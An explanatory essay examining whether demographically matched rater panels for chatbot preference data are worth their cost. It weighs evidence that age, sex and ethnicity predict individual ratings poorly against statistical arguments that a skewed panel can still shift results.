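# Does it matter that demographics predict little? The debate over demographically representative rater panels

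## Rater panels, quotas and the argument against them

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge what the chatbots write. A rater reads two or more responses to the same message and picks the best, or gives each one a score. Developers use these judgements to train a model further or to rank finished models. The group of raters used for one such exercise is called a rater panel. Some developers and researchers recruit the panel to match a country's population on age, sex, ethnicity and similar traits. This takes a lot of extra work, and the case for it looks weak if those traits predict little about how any one person will judge a response.

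### What raters do

Raters do different tasks in different projects. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by the recruitment platform Prolific. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three exchanges, sending every message to both, then chose a winner or a tie on four qualities, such as task performance and trustworthiness, and overall. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta for which raters picked one response out of four. Other projects collect scores. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues), raters used a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and its position was recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

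The usual way of turning such choices into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Raters rank alternative responses. Where several raters have judged the same response, the developers combine their judgements, for instance by majority. From the rankings the developers build a reward model, a second program that assigns a score to any response, including the vast number that no rater ever sees. They then adjust the chatbot so that it produces responses with higher scores. (A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the raters' choices directly. It needs the raters just as much.)

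A few people can produce a large number of judgements. Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness contains about 169,000 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues put the number of raters at 115, and most of the comparisons came from 28 of them.

A leaderboard needs no training step. Petrova and colleagues assumed that the stronger of two chatbots is more likely to win, then estimated a strength for each of 28 chatbots to best fit the recorded wins, losses and ties. A chatbot's published score is its expected number of points from playing each of the other 27 once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

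Raters can disagree because they want different things, and then their average preference depends on whom developers ask. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), developers often assume instead that each response has one fixed probability of beating its rival, and they treat disagreement between raters as noise around that probability. Noise averages out, so under this assumption any large enough panel would give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others prefer a secular one. Suppose that every religious rater picks the religious reply and every other rater picks the secular one. A panel of 60 religious and 40 secular raters would favor the religious reply, and a panel with the numbers reversed would favor the secular one. A developer who goes by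 majorities would train a different chatbot from each panel, even though no rater made a mistake.

### Quotas, weights and volunteers

A demographic quota is a target for how many panel members must come from each category of a trait such as age, sex or ethnicity. Prolific gives the example of Asian women aged 30 to 40, who get a share of the places similar to their share of the British population. Prolific's standard quota sample crosses five age brackets with five ethnic groups and two sexes, which makes 50 cells to fill.

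Prolific fills each quota cell mostly on a first-come, first-served basis, so the quota determines how many people from each group take part but not which ones. This leaves the panel open to self-selection, because people who volunteer to rate tend to differ from those who don't, even within the same demographic group. A 62-year-old who signs up online to test chatbots for £9 an hour may well be unusual for that age, and a quota on age doesn't correct for that. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on pairs of responses, relies on volunteers and has no quotas, which is one of Petrova and colleagues' criticisms of it.

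Researchers can also reweight the panel after collection, counting some raters' judgements more than others' so that the totals match the population. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population and 25 per cent of the panel, each of its members counts as 10/25, or 0.4, of a rater. Petrova and colleagues recruited from 22 overlapping groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and collected roughly similar numbers of comparisons from each, between 1,848 and 2,636. This meant oversampling small groups, or recruiting more of their members than their share of the population would give. The researchers then reweighted the overall ranking to match British and American census figures, so that the oversampled groups did not dominate it. Like a quota, reweighting cannot bring in the older people who stayed away, because it only gives more weight to those who volunteered.

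A rater panel can misrepresent the population through chance error or composition bias. Chance error comes from the luck of the draw and shrinks as the panel grows. If the population splits evenly between two responses, a random panel of 100 will typically miss the true figure by about five percentage points, and a random panel of 10,000 by about half a point. Composition bias comes from having the wrong mix of groups on the panel, and adding more raters in the same mix does not reduce it. A website with a million young voters and few old ones will measure young people's taste very precisely but can still be wrong about the population's. Quotas and reweighting are meant to remove composition bias.

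### Representative of whom, and on what

A representative panel is one whose shares match a named population on named traits, though people often use the word without naming either. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace this problem to Anders Nicolai Kiaer, the statistician who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Kiaer compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents throughout. No sample can match its population that completely, because there is no end to the possible traits and the sample would also have to match on every combination of them. Ten traits with three categories each already make 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people who took part in HUMAINE. Somebody has to choose the traits, and Chasalow and Levy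 conclude that the word "representative" can "rarely stand alone".

Even a single company may offer panels matched on different traits. Prolific's standard representative sample is matched on age, sex and ethnicity, while its political sample replaces ethnicity with political affiliation. Either sample could be badly off on the trait it leaves out. Larger survey panels match on more traits. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* describes samples from Ipsos and similar firms matched on age, sex, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses the most traits of these examples. It borrows from sortition, the choosing of panels by lottery, and sets quotas for a panel of 145 on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The target population is American adults, but the quotas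 don't cover country of residence, and the panel, drawn from an international pool, includes people recruited outside the United States.

Community Alignment also used two different target populations within a single project. Zhang and colleagues collected data twice in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For a survey of what people want from chatbots, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country and matched them to the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States on race too. For the dataset, a data-labelling firm recruited 3,603 raters who were supposed to mirror each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, education and ethnicity. Where there were no figures on the ethnicity of AI users, national figures were used instead.

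The recruits were far from the target mix. In India, 69 per cent were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the rating software that they needed help by live video call. The instructions were in English, which probably made less educated raters harder to find outside the United States. Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, then used an algorithm to select 2,215 raters whose mix came close to the targets for age, gender and ethnicity. Every category was within a margin of 5 per cent except the over-55s in France and Italy, for whom the margin was widened to 10. The researchers gave up on matching education, and about 77 per cent of raters in the balanced American subset had at least completed a post-secondary qualification. They recorded political leaning but did not match on it.

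"Balanced on ethnicity" also means different things in different countries. In the United States, the categories are the familiar racial and ethnic ones. In France, raters are divided into immigrants and non-immigrants, in Italy into Italians and foreign nationals, and in India into Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other, because official data on ethnicity there are limited or missing.

Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "representative" for the YouGov survey rather than these subsets, although their abstract calls the whole dataset the "most representative" of its kind. Kirk and colleagues had used the word for British and American samples matched on the same three traits, age, gender and ethnicity. Both uses are defensible, but they cover different kinds of matching. A finding that these three traits do not predict ratings would count against balancing on them, but would leave open whether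 YouGov's matching on education and region is worth the money.

### Explaining variation

Ratings differ from person to person, and some of that difference may line up with the groups people belong to. Variance explained, written R², is the share of the differences between ratings that is accounted for by knowing the raters' groups. It runs from 0, when every group has the same average, to 1, when everybody within a group gives the same rating and only the groups differ. In symbols:

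$$R^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here y_i is person i's rating, ȳ is the average of all ratings, ȳ_g is the average within group g, and n_g is the number of people in that group. The denominator is the sum of the squared differences between each person's rating and the overall average. The numerator is the same sum with each person's rating replaced by their group's average. For choices between two responses, the same formula works with one response coded as 1 and the other as 0.

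In an invented example, two groups of equal size score a response from 1 to 100. One group averages 55 and the other 65, and the standard deviation within each group is 20 points. Each group's average is 5 points from the overall average of 60, so the variance between groups is 25. The variance within groups is 400, which brings the total to 425. R² is therefore 25/425, or about 0.06, even though the two averages differ by 10 points.

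Group membership barely helps predict one person's rating. Someone who guesses 60 for everybody will be off by about 20.6 points (the square root of 425), and someone who knows each rater's group will be off by 20. R² measures how much knowing the group improves these predictions.

The group averages differ by ten points, which any panel of decent size would detect. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* makes the same distinction between predicting one person's vote from their demographics and finding a small difference between groups across thousands of people.

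Whether a different mix of raters would change the panel's result depends on how far the groups differ, how skewed the mix is and how close the competing responses' scores are, none of which can be worked out from R² alone. If the lower-scoring group fills 80 per cent of the places instead of 50, the panel's average for a response drops from 60 to 57. A rival response that averages 40 with both groups would still lose, but one that averages 58 with both would wrongly win.

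### The argument in steps

Statisticians have long had a reason for matching a sample on traits they can see, which is that those traits may go along with others they cannot. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook illustration. A researcher wants the average length of people's right arms and already knows the length of their left arms. Picking people whose left arms are close to average will work well, because left and right arms are nearly the same length. In a rater panel, age and ethnicity play the part of the left arm and ratings the part of the right. If the two hardly go together, it is hard to see what the matching achieves. Hence the argument against quotas:

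1. Demographic traits explain little of the variation in ratings.
2. The purpose of demographic quotas is to capture that variation.
3. So demographic quotas are pointless.

Prolific comes close to stating step 2 when it writes, "Demographics were always a proxy for the person." But it has not drawn the argument's conclusion, and it still recruits by demographic group to keep its samples representative.

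Whether step 2 is true depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for. OpenAI used raters this way for InstructGPT in 2022, when it screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent. This role doesn't require a representative panel, whatever demographics predict. Raters may instead supply evidence. If the evidence is about what the public prefers, the panel should mirror the public, and step 2 describes the purpose of quotas fairly well. If it is about a fact, such as whether a response would hurt people, Coyne thinks a wide range of backgrounds matters more than exact proportions, since people often see harms to themselves that outsiders miss.

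The remaining possibility is that raters have authority. They act as a "mini-legislature", and developers have a reason to follow their choices because of who made them. On this view, the raters' authority depends on random or representative selection, so step 2 is false, or at least badly incomplete. Developers would also have to agree to be bound by the raters' choices, which Coyne observes they seldom do explicitly.

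The statistical reply to the argument is that step 3 does not follow even if both premises are true, because a trait that predicts individuals poorly can still shift a panel's total when the panel's mix is far enough from representative. The reply from particular items is that step 1 overlooks large differences over certain responses, which a small average effect can hide. The replies from fairness and legitimacy are both objections to step 2. According to the reply from fairness, quotas may also protect small groups whose judgements a majority would otherwise outweigh. According to the reply from legitimacy, descriptive representation, meaning representation by people with similar traits or experience, can help give a procedure a rightful claim to be accepted even if it changes no result.

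## The case that demographic quotas achieve little

The argument against quotas starts from the premise that demographic traits explain little of the variation in ratings, and most recent evidence supports that premise. Researchers have found mostly weak demographic patterns, or none, in votes between chatbots, ratings of single texts and advice about everyday dilemmas. The clearest exception is political opinion surveys.

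### Predicting the winning chatbot

By June 2026, Prolific had collected 50,769 votes in HUMAINE, excluding ties, from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States. Its researchers tried to predict the winners from the conversations alone. They measured the responses' length, structure, hedging and flattery of the user, along with a language model's rating of their quality, and trained a program on these measurements. The program picked the winner about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, and tuning changed its accuracy by no more than half a percentage point.

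Prolific's researchers then added information about the rater, including profiles and past judgements. They showed a language model a rater's earlier reasoning before asking it to pick the winner, and they also sorted raters into hidden classes with different tastes. The hidden classes made no difference, and the language model's accuracy changed by about a point. If someone's past choices do so little to predict their next one, it would be surprising if their age or sex predicted it better.

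There are two ways to read a ceiling like this. Perhaps raters mostly agree about which response is better and the misses are close calls. Prolific leans this way, having found that the program did well when one response was clearly stronger and badly when the two looked alike on every measure. Or perhaps raters have stable tastes that nobody has yet learned to measure. Prolific doesn't claim that the remaining third is noise, and it would have to give the same people the same comparisons twice to find out, which it has not done. (It also suggests that the ceiling comes from the questionnaire, because a single factor accounts for 65 per cent of the variance in raters' answers. The match with 66 may well be an accident. A share of variance starts from 0 and a success rate in a two-way choice starts from 50, so the two numbers are on different scales.)

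Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1 per cent of the variation in how much raters wrote in optional comment boxes, which it took as a sign of engagement. Its report presents this figure, the most quotable in it, as being about how people judge, and later about how a person will vote. But the report gives no such figure for which response wins, so a sceptic who writes that demographics explain 1 per cent of preferences is claiming more than Prolific measured.

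The evidence on judging style is better. For each of 48,864 votes, Prolific compared the rater's overall choice with their choices on four separate qualities. In about 42 per cent of votes, the rater preferred the same chatbot overall and on every quality, with at most one tie. In about 41 per cent, some qualities favoured the rater's overall choice and the others were tied. In the remaining 17 per cent, the rater chose one chatbot overall but preferred the other on at least one quality. These styles are partly habits, since a rater who had shown a pattern once was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again. But they are almost unrelated to demographics. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was about 0.05, and each group's share of any style was within about a percentage point of what its size would suggest.

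This finding is still about how people decide, and two equally decisive raters can pick opposite winners. Older and younger raters could weigh the four qualities the same way and still disagree about which chatbot is more trustworthy. HUMAINE's rankings do shift somewhat between groups.

Prolific also has a commercial interest in the result, but it is unclear which result would benefit it more. The company sells quota samples, so it has little reason to understate the importance of demographics. But it is now recontacting HUMAINE participants to measure their psychology and their attitudes to AI, and it would presumably like these measures to be more useful than age and ethnicity. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because Prolific does not release the conversations, fearing that developers would train on them.

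### Predicting ratings by strangers

An academic study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), tested demographic traits more directly by asking whether a language model could learn to predict individuals' ratings from them. The researchers combined five existing datasets containing 147,297 ratings from 2,614 American raters. The raters judged the intimacy or sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of conversations with a chatbot. All five datasets recorded gender, age, race and education.

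The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on four versions of the same data. The first contained only the text and the rating. The second added the rater's four traits, the third instead added an arbitrary number that identified the rater, and the fourth added both. The researchers repeated each training run 30 times to detect even small differences.

The first test used new texts rated by people whose other ratings were in the model's training data. The four traits improved the model's predictions a little, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number did not improve the predictions.

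The researchers then tested the model on raters who were not in its training data. An identifying number is useless for a new rater, but traits should still help. If older women in the training data tended to find blunt emails rude, the model could predict that a new older woman would too. On all five tasks, adding traits brought a negligible improvement over the text alone. This is the test that bears on quotas, because someone recruiting a panel knows the volunteers' traits but has not yet seen their ratings.

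Traits had helped with familiar raters because some combinations of traits belong to only one person. In the intimacy data, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but just one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no more than a high-school education, so his four traits identify him. Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters with unique and common combinations. They found that the large gains came from the unique combinations, with no consistent gain for the common ones, where the model would have needed to learn something about the group.

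A model's failure to learn a pattern doesn't prove that the pattern is absent. For chatbot safety, the model had 86 raters to learn from, and only a handful shared any given combination of the four traits, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between groups. For sentiment, however, the model had 1,036 raters, and the traits didn't help there either.

Orlikowski and three co-authors had already reported in 2023, in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, that demographic traits add nothing once a model has the rater's identity. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's characteristics from their group's average. The 2023 work had not tried combinations of traits, so single traits may have been too crude. The 2025 experiments closed much of that gap. By contrast, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority Is Wrong*, found that demographic traits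 improved predictions and that identifying numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and leave it to future work to determine whether the datasets or the models explain it.

### Demographics against past ratings

A weak result for demographics would mean little if nothing else predicted ratings either. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares traits with other kinds of information about the same raters. The researchers trained a model on half of the raters in each dataset and tested it on the other half, using five random splits. The model received the text to be rated, either alone or with one kind of information about the rater: all of the rater's recorded traits, a sample of the rater's past ratings, or what the researchers call a value profile.

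A value profile is a short list of a rater's values and beliefs, such as "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior". A second language model inferred each profile from the rater's past ratings, so the profile summarizes earlier behavior and may be wrong about the person's actual values.

The table gives the percentage of ratings that the model predicted correctly.

| Dataset | No information | Demographic traits | Inferred values | Past ratings |
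|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (toxicity of chatbot conversations) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| OpinionQA (American opinion survey) | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 |
| PRISM (choices between chatbot responses) | 56.6 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 58.0 |

On toxicity and hate speech, demographic traits made no difference to predictions beyond the margin of error. The hate speech dataset recorded 18 facts about each rater, far more than any quota would use, including religion, parenthood, political affiliation and whether the person had been a target of toxic content. Together, these added 0.2 points, while past ratings added more than five points on both datasets. Raters therefore differ in stable ways that their demographic traits mostly don't predict.

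OpinionQA is the exception, but it still supports the sceptic's case. It shows that the method can detect a strong demographic pattern, which makes the null results elsewhere more believable. However, OpinionQA has about 10,000 respondents and DICES has 160 raters, so small effects had a much better chance of showing up in OpinionQA. Nearly all the gain also came from politics. Knowing only a respondent's political ideology raised accuracy from 52.0 to 59.2 per cent, while knowing only their race raised it to 52.5, and only their sex or education to 52.1. A panel matched on age, sex and ethnicity would leave out the one kind of trait that made much difference. That might be a reason to recruit by opinion, but it doesn't support the usual quotas.

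PRISM is the only one of these datasets in which people chose between chatbot responses, as most rater panels do, and its results are inconclusive. It contains about 8,000 choices, and most of its figures have a margin of error of around two points. Even knowing a rater's own past choices raised prediction accuracy by only 1.4 points. The evidence that demographics predict little is therefore stronger for ratings of single texts than for choices between responses, the task that matters most here.

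Sorensen and colleagues also looked for groups that would predict ratings better than demographic ones. They picked two contrasting value profiles for DICES, one describing a person who tolerates offensive language and the other a person who reacts strongly to hostility, and assigned each rater to the profile that better fitted their past ratings. With no information about the rater, the model reached 71.8 per cent accuracy, and no single demographic trait improved on that. Knowing the rater's group raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent, nearly as high as giving every rater an individual profile. When the researchers used four groups, each had almost the same demographic mix.

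### Comparing group averages

Group averages can differ even where traits predict individuals poorly, so they need checking separately. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports about 23,000 judgements from 550 people, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom. Ten people judged each of its 2,262 everyday dilemmas by choosing the better of two opposed actions. In one, somebody has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. Booking counts as the impulsive action and waiting as the opposite. Others concerned empathy, assertiveness and emotional control.

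The researchers calculated each group's support rate, the share of its judgements that favored the action showing the trait. The rates were close. English and American raters both supported the empathetic action at a rate of 0.42. For impulsiveness, the four age groups ranged from 0.41 to 0.43. The widest gap by age or nationality was between raters under 35, who supported the empathetic action at a rate of 0.47, and those aged 45 to 54, who supported it at 0.41.

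If two groups of equal size had these support rates, R² would be about 0.004. The six-point difference is probably not due to chance alone, since it is about three times the standard error expected if every judgement were independent. But each person judged many dilemmas, so the judgements were not independent and the true standard error is larger.

These averages cover hundreds of dilemmas, so they can hide differences between groups on particular dilemmas. Young raters might favor the empathetic action much more often than older raters in dilemmas about friends and much less often in dilemmas about work, and the two differences would cancel out. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the support rates as consistent across age, gender and nationality, which is true of the totals but may not be true of individual dilemmas. Another limit is that the raters judged what a person should do, which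 is not quite the same as judging how well a chatbot phrased its advice.

### When the responses are nearly alike

A defender of quotas can answer that the raters in some of these studies had little to disagree about. If both chatbots give a secular reply to the user who writes about a loss, religious raters have no religious reply to vote for. They will choose on length or tone as everyone else does, and religion will appear to predict nothing. The same would be true of age, ethnicity or any other trait. When the two responses are nearly identical, every group will split roughly evenly and R² will be near zero, however much the groups differ in what they would like to read.

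Chatbots do resemble one another in this way. In the research behind Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in five countries and found that the responses of 21 models matched only 41 per cent of their preferences. People wanted a wider range of responses than the models offered. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that on dilemmas where human raters split about evenly between the two actions, a single model recommended the same action more than 90 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers took one response from each of ten models of different families, on average at least 83 per cent of those responses still favored the same action. A rater who compares two leading chatbots may therefore often be choosing between two wordings of the same advice.

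This is a serious objection to the HUMAINE result, and it may also explain why the PRISM choices were so hard to predict. It has much less force against the other evidence. The raters in the toxicity and hate speech datasets scored one text at a time, so they never had to choose between two similar texts. Their past ratings could also predict how they disagreed, so there was a real pattern for demographics to capture. Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote their dilemmas so that the two actions were opposites.

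The sceptic can also use the objection that the responses on offer are too alike for groups to express their different preferences. If so, a panel with the right demographic mix will produce much the same data as a panel with the wrong one, and the developer gains little from paying for the quota. It would make more sense to spend the money on more varied responses first. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used prompts that lead a model to write responses that differ from one another. But once the responses vary, demographic differences may appear, and the low figures from HUMAINE would not be a safe guide to whether quotas are still a waste.

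### What quotas cost

It matters that quotas achieve little because they make recruitment slower or more expensive. A quota sample is complete only when its slowest cell is full. Suppose a panel has 300 places and one combination of age, sex and ethnicity makes up 1 per cent of the population, so it gets three of them. If only one volunteer in a thousand has that combination, the recruiter must either wait for about 3,000 volunteers, most of whom won't get a place, or pay more to find the three people elsewhere.

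Community Alignment had a version of this problem. Even after the extra recruitment, its balanced subset left out 1,388 of the 3,603 raters, or 39 per cent. Those raters' judgements are still useful for other purposes, but they don't contribute to results based on the balanced subset. A developer who dropped the demographic targets could use every rater's judgements, which would reduce chance error.

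A less obvious problem with demographic quotas is that they can give false assurance. The two kinds of rater in DICES, tolerant and sensitive, occur in similar proportions across demographic groups. A standard quota would therefore allow a hypothetical panel that matched the national population exactly on age, sex and ethnicity but was four-fifths tolerant, perhaps because sensitive people avoid jobs that involve reading abuse. A chatbot trained on that panel's judgements would be too permissive for much of the public. The developer could still truthfully call the panel representative on three traits, and readers would probably take that as a reason to trust its toxicity ratings, when someone might otherwise have asked how its members felt about offensive language.

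Sceptics also worry about stereotyping. Dividing a panel into demographic cells makes it tempting to report that a chatbot is "preferred by UK over-55s", as though people over 55 had a shared taste. Sorensen and colleagues consider the risk of stereotyping high whenever a model assigns each group a single answer, because that leaves no room for disagreement within the group. They add that people don't choose most of their demographic traits, and that it may be fairer to represent someone by values they endorse. This seems to me a weaker argument against quotas than the other two, because a quota only determines who gets a place. A developer can recruit by quota without treating the three people in a cell as spokespeople for everybody like them, and without publishing results by group.

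None of these four works concludes that developers should abandon demographic quotas. Orlikowski and colleagues direct their warning at people who use language models to simulate human raters from a demographic description. Sorensen and colleagues write that demographic information can still be worth collecting to check for disparities between groups and ensure representation. Taubenfeld and colleagues found stable support rates, but they recommend a larger and more culturally varied pool of raters for future work. Prolific still recruits by demographic group despite its findings. Sceptics who conclude that quotas are pointless are drawing their own inference, which assumes that traits have little effect on a whole panel's result because they poorly predict one person's rating.

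## How far a weak predictor can shift a panel's result

Demographic quotas barely reduce chance error when traits explain about 1 per cent of the differences between ratings, as the sceptic says. But a panel with the wrong mix of groups can still have an average several points away from the population's, enough to change the winner of a close comparison.

### Chance error

Suppose a recruiter draws n people at random from the whole population and each makes one choice or gives one score. The chance error in the panel's average has variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of ratings across the population. The standard error, σ/√n, is roughly how far the panel's average typically falls from the population's.

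Now suppose that the recruiter gives each group its population share of the places and draws people at random within each group. Statisticians call this proportionate stratification. Luck can no longer put too many members of one group on the panel, so differences between the groups' averages stop contributing to chance error. Only the differences within groups remain, and they make up a share 1 − R² of the total variance:

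$$\text{variance of the panel average}=\frac{\sigma^2(1-R^2)}{n}$$

In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Kalton, Brick and Lê derive an equivalent result and convert such reductions into an effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would be equally precise. At an R² of 0.01, a quota panel of 1,000 has an effective sample size of 1,000/0.99, or about 1,010, so filling the quota cells saves the developer from recruiting about ten more people. For a choice that splits the population about evenly, the standard error falls from 1.58 percentage points to 1.57.

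Even this small gain overstates the benefit of quotas, because the formula assumes a random draw within each group, while recruiters such as Prolific mostly take whoever comes first. Groups would have to differ far more for quotas to improve precision much. At an R² of 0.5, the same panel would be as precise as one of 2,000 people without quotas.

Oversampling reduces precision by much more than proportionate quotas increase it. Kalton and colleagues give the example of a country with 80 per cent of its people in one region and 20 per cent in the other, where a survey samples 1,000 people from each. They calculate that, if the regions have the same average and spread, the reweighted national result from these 2,000 people is only as precise as one from a random sample of 1,471. That loss may be worth accepting to learn about the smaller region, but not if only the national figure matters.

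Proportionate stratification can also make a result slightly less precise. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (Klaassen and Lenstra, 2008) shows this for questions with two possible answers. Drawing without replacement makes a sample more precise because nobody appears in it twice, but splitting the draw between groups loses a little of that precision. If the groups don't differ, stratification brings no gain to offset the loss. For m groups of equal size in a population of N, the variance is multiplied by at most (N − 1)/(N − m). With 50 groups and 50 million people, that is an increase of about one part in a million.

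### Composition bias

If the panel's mix of groups is wrong, its average will be off by

$$\text{bias}=\sum_g (q_g-p_g)\,\bar{y}_g$$

where q_g is group g's share of the panel, p_g is its share of the population and ȳ_g is its average rating. For now, assume that the members of each group who join the panel are typical of that group. Panel size does not appear in the formula.

Suppose two groups of equal size choose between responses A and B, and 54 per cent of the first group and 42 per cent of the second prefer A. The population prefers B, with 48 per cent for A. If the first group fills 80 per cent of the panel, A's expected share is 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 42, or 51.6 per cent, and the panel prefers A. A's share is 3.6 points higher in the panel than in the population, which matches the formula's result of 0.3 × 54 − 0.3 × 42.

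Group membership explains only about 1.4 per cent of the variation here. Each group's average is 6 points from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 36. The total variance of a choice that splits 48 to 52 is 48 × 52, or 2,496. R² is the first variance divided by the second, 36/2,496.

The table compares this skewed panel with one that has the right mix.

| Panel | Expected share for A | Standard error | Chance that most raters prefer A |
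|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 raters, split 50/50 | 48.0% | 1.6 points | about 10% |
| 1,000 raters, split 80/20 | 51.6% | 1.6 points | about 85% |
| 10,000 raters, split 50/50 | 48.0% | 0.5 points | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 raters, split 80/20 | 51.6% | 0.5 points | 99.9% |

The bias is a little over twice the standard error with 1,000 raters and about seven times the standard error with 10,000. The extra raters make the balanced panel almost certain to get the right answer and the skewed panel almost certain to get the wrong one. Measured by average squared error, the skewed panel of 1,000 is as accurate as a random sample of about 160 people. Expanding the skewed panel to 10,000 raises the equivalent sample to only about 190, and adding more raters could never raise it above 193.

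In this example, the standard error is larger than the bias when a panel has fewer than about 190 raters, so a developer with 50 raters would do better to recruit more people of any kind than to worry about the demographic mix.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a general identity for such errors. For any dataset, however someone collected it, the gap between the sample average and the population average is exactly

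$$\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

where f is the fraction of the population in the sample and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Using a large survey about the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. That looks like nothing. But if 1 per cent of eligible voters had responded, about 2.3 million people, the error would have been 0.005 × √99 × 50, or about 2.5 points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of the same size. As Meng puts it, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

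A developer who publishes only the standard error gives readers no sign of the problem. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, concludes from this work that error bars should show the total error, not just the part due to sampling.

The 3.6-point bias changes the winner only because the population was almost evenly split. Real differences between groups may be smaller than the 12 points assumed here. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a six-point gap between two age groups in support for the empathetic action. With that gap, moving a panel of those groups from an even split to 80/20 would shift its support by only 1.8 points.

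The example also shows why tests of predictive accuracy, which supplied much of the sceptic's evidence, can miss a shift like this. Guessing B for everyone would be right 52 per cent of the time, and guessing from each person's group would be right 56 per cent. So a gain of a few points in accuracy can accompany a bias large enough to reverse a result. If both groups lean the same way, say 66 and 54 per cent for A, the best guess is A for everyone, and knowing the group doesn't improve accuracy. An 80/20 panel would still overstate A's support by 3.6 points. It would pick the right winner, but a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by how often they win would give A too high a score.

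### The largest possible bias

A developer who knows R² and the panel's mix can work out the largest bias that the mix could cause. The panel shares and the population shares each add up to 1, so subtracting the overall average ȳ from every group's average leaves the sum unchanged:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_g (q_g-p_g)(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})$$

Next, divide the first factor in each term by √p_g and multiply the second by it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, then gives

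$$|\text{bias}|\le\sqrt{\sum_g p_g(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})^2}\times\sqrt{\sum_g\frac{(q_g-p_g)^2}{p_g}}$$

Under the first square root is the variance between groups, which equals σ²R². So the bound is

$$|\text{bias}|\le\sigma\times\sqrt{R^2}\times\sqrt{\sum_g\frac{(q_g-p_g)^2}{p_g}}$$

The last factor measures how unbalanced the panel is. It is 0 when every group has its population share, and √(0.09/0.5 + 0.09/0.5) = 0.6 for the 80/20 panel. The standard deviation is about 50 points and √R² is about 0.12, so the bound is 50 × 0.12 × 0.6 = 3.6 points, which is the bias already found. The size of the bias always equals the bound when there are two groups, but it is usually smaller when there are more, because some errors in the mix cancel out. For example, a panel with too many people from two groups, one favoring A and the other favoring B equally strongly, may still get close to the right answer.

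The table applies the bound to two groups of equal size and a choice that splits the population about evenly.

| R² | Panel split 60/40 | Panel split 70/30 | Panel split 80/20 | Panel split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.9 |

Chance error and composition bias depend on R² in different ways, so the sceptic's inference fails. An R² of 0.01 lowers the variance of the panel average by only 1%. But the bound on composition bias contains the square root of R², which is 0.1, so the bias can reach a tenth of the standard deviation multiplied by the imbalance. Making R² a hundred times smaller makes the largest possible bias only ten times smaller.

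The top row still supports the sceptic. If traits explain a thousandth of the variance and the panel is only mildly skewed, quotas correct an error of less than a point, which few developers would pay to remove. R² must also be for the comparison in question, because an average over many comparisons can be low even when a few have a high R² and therefore a much higher bound. Very small groups can hardly change the panel's overall result, whatever they prefer, so the case for recruiting them has to rest on other grounds.

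### Reweighting instead of quotas

Reweighting after collection removes the same bias, so someone can accept this argument and still object to quotas. In the 80/20 panel, each member of the larger group would count as 0.625 of a rater (0.5/0.8) and each member of the smaller group as 2.5 raters (0.5/0.2). A's expected share would then return to 48 per cent.

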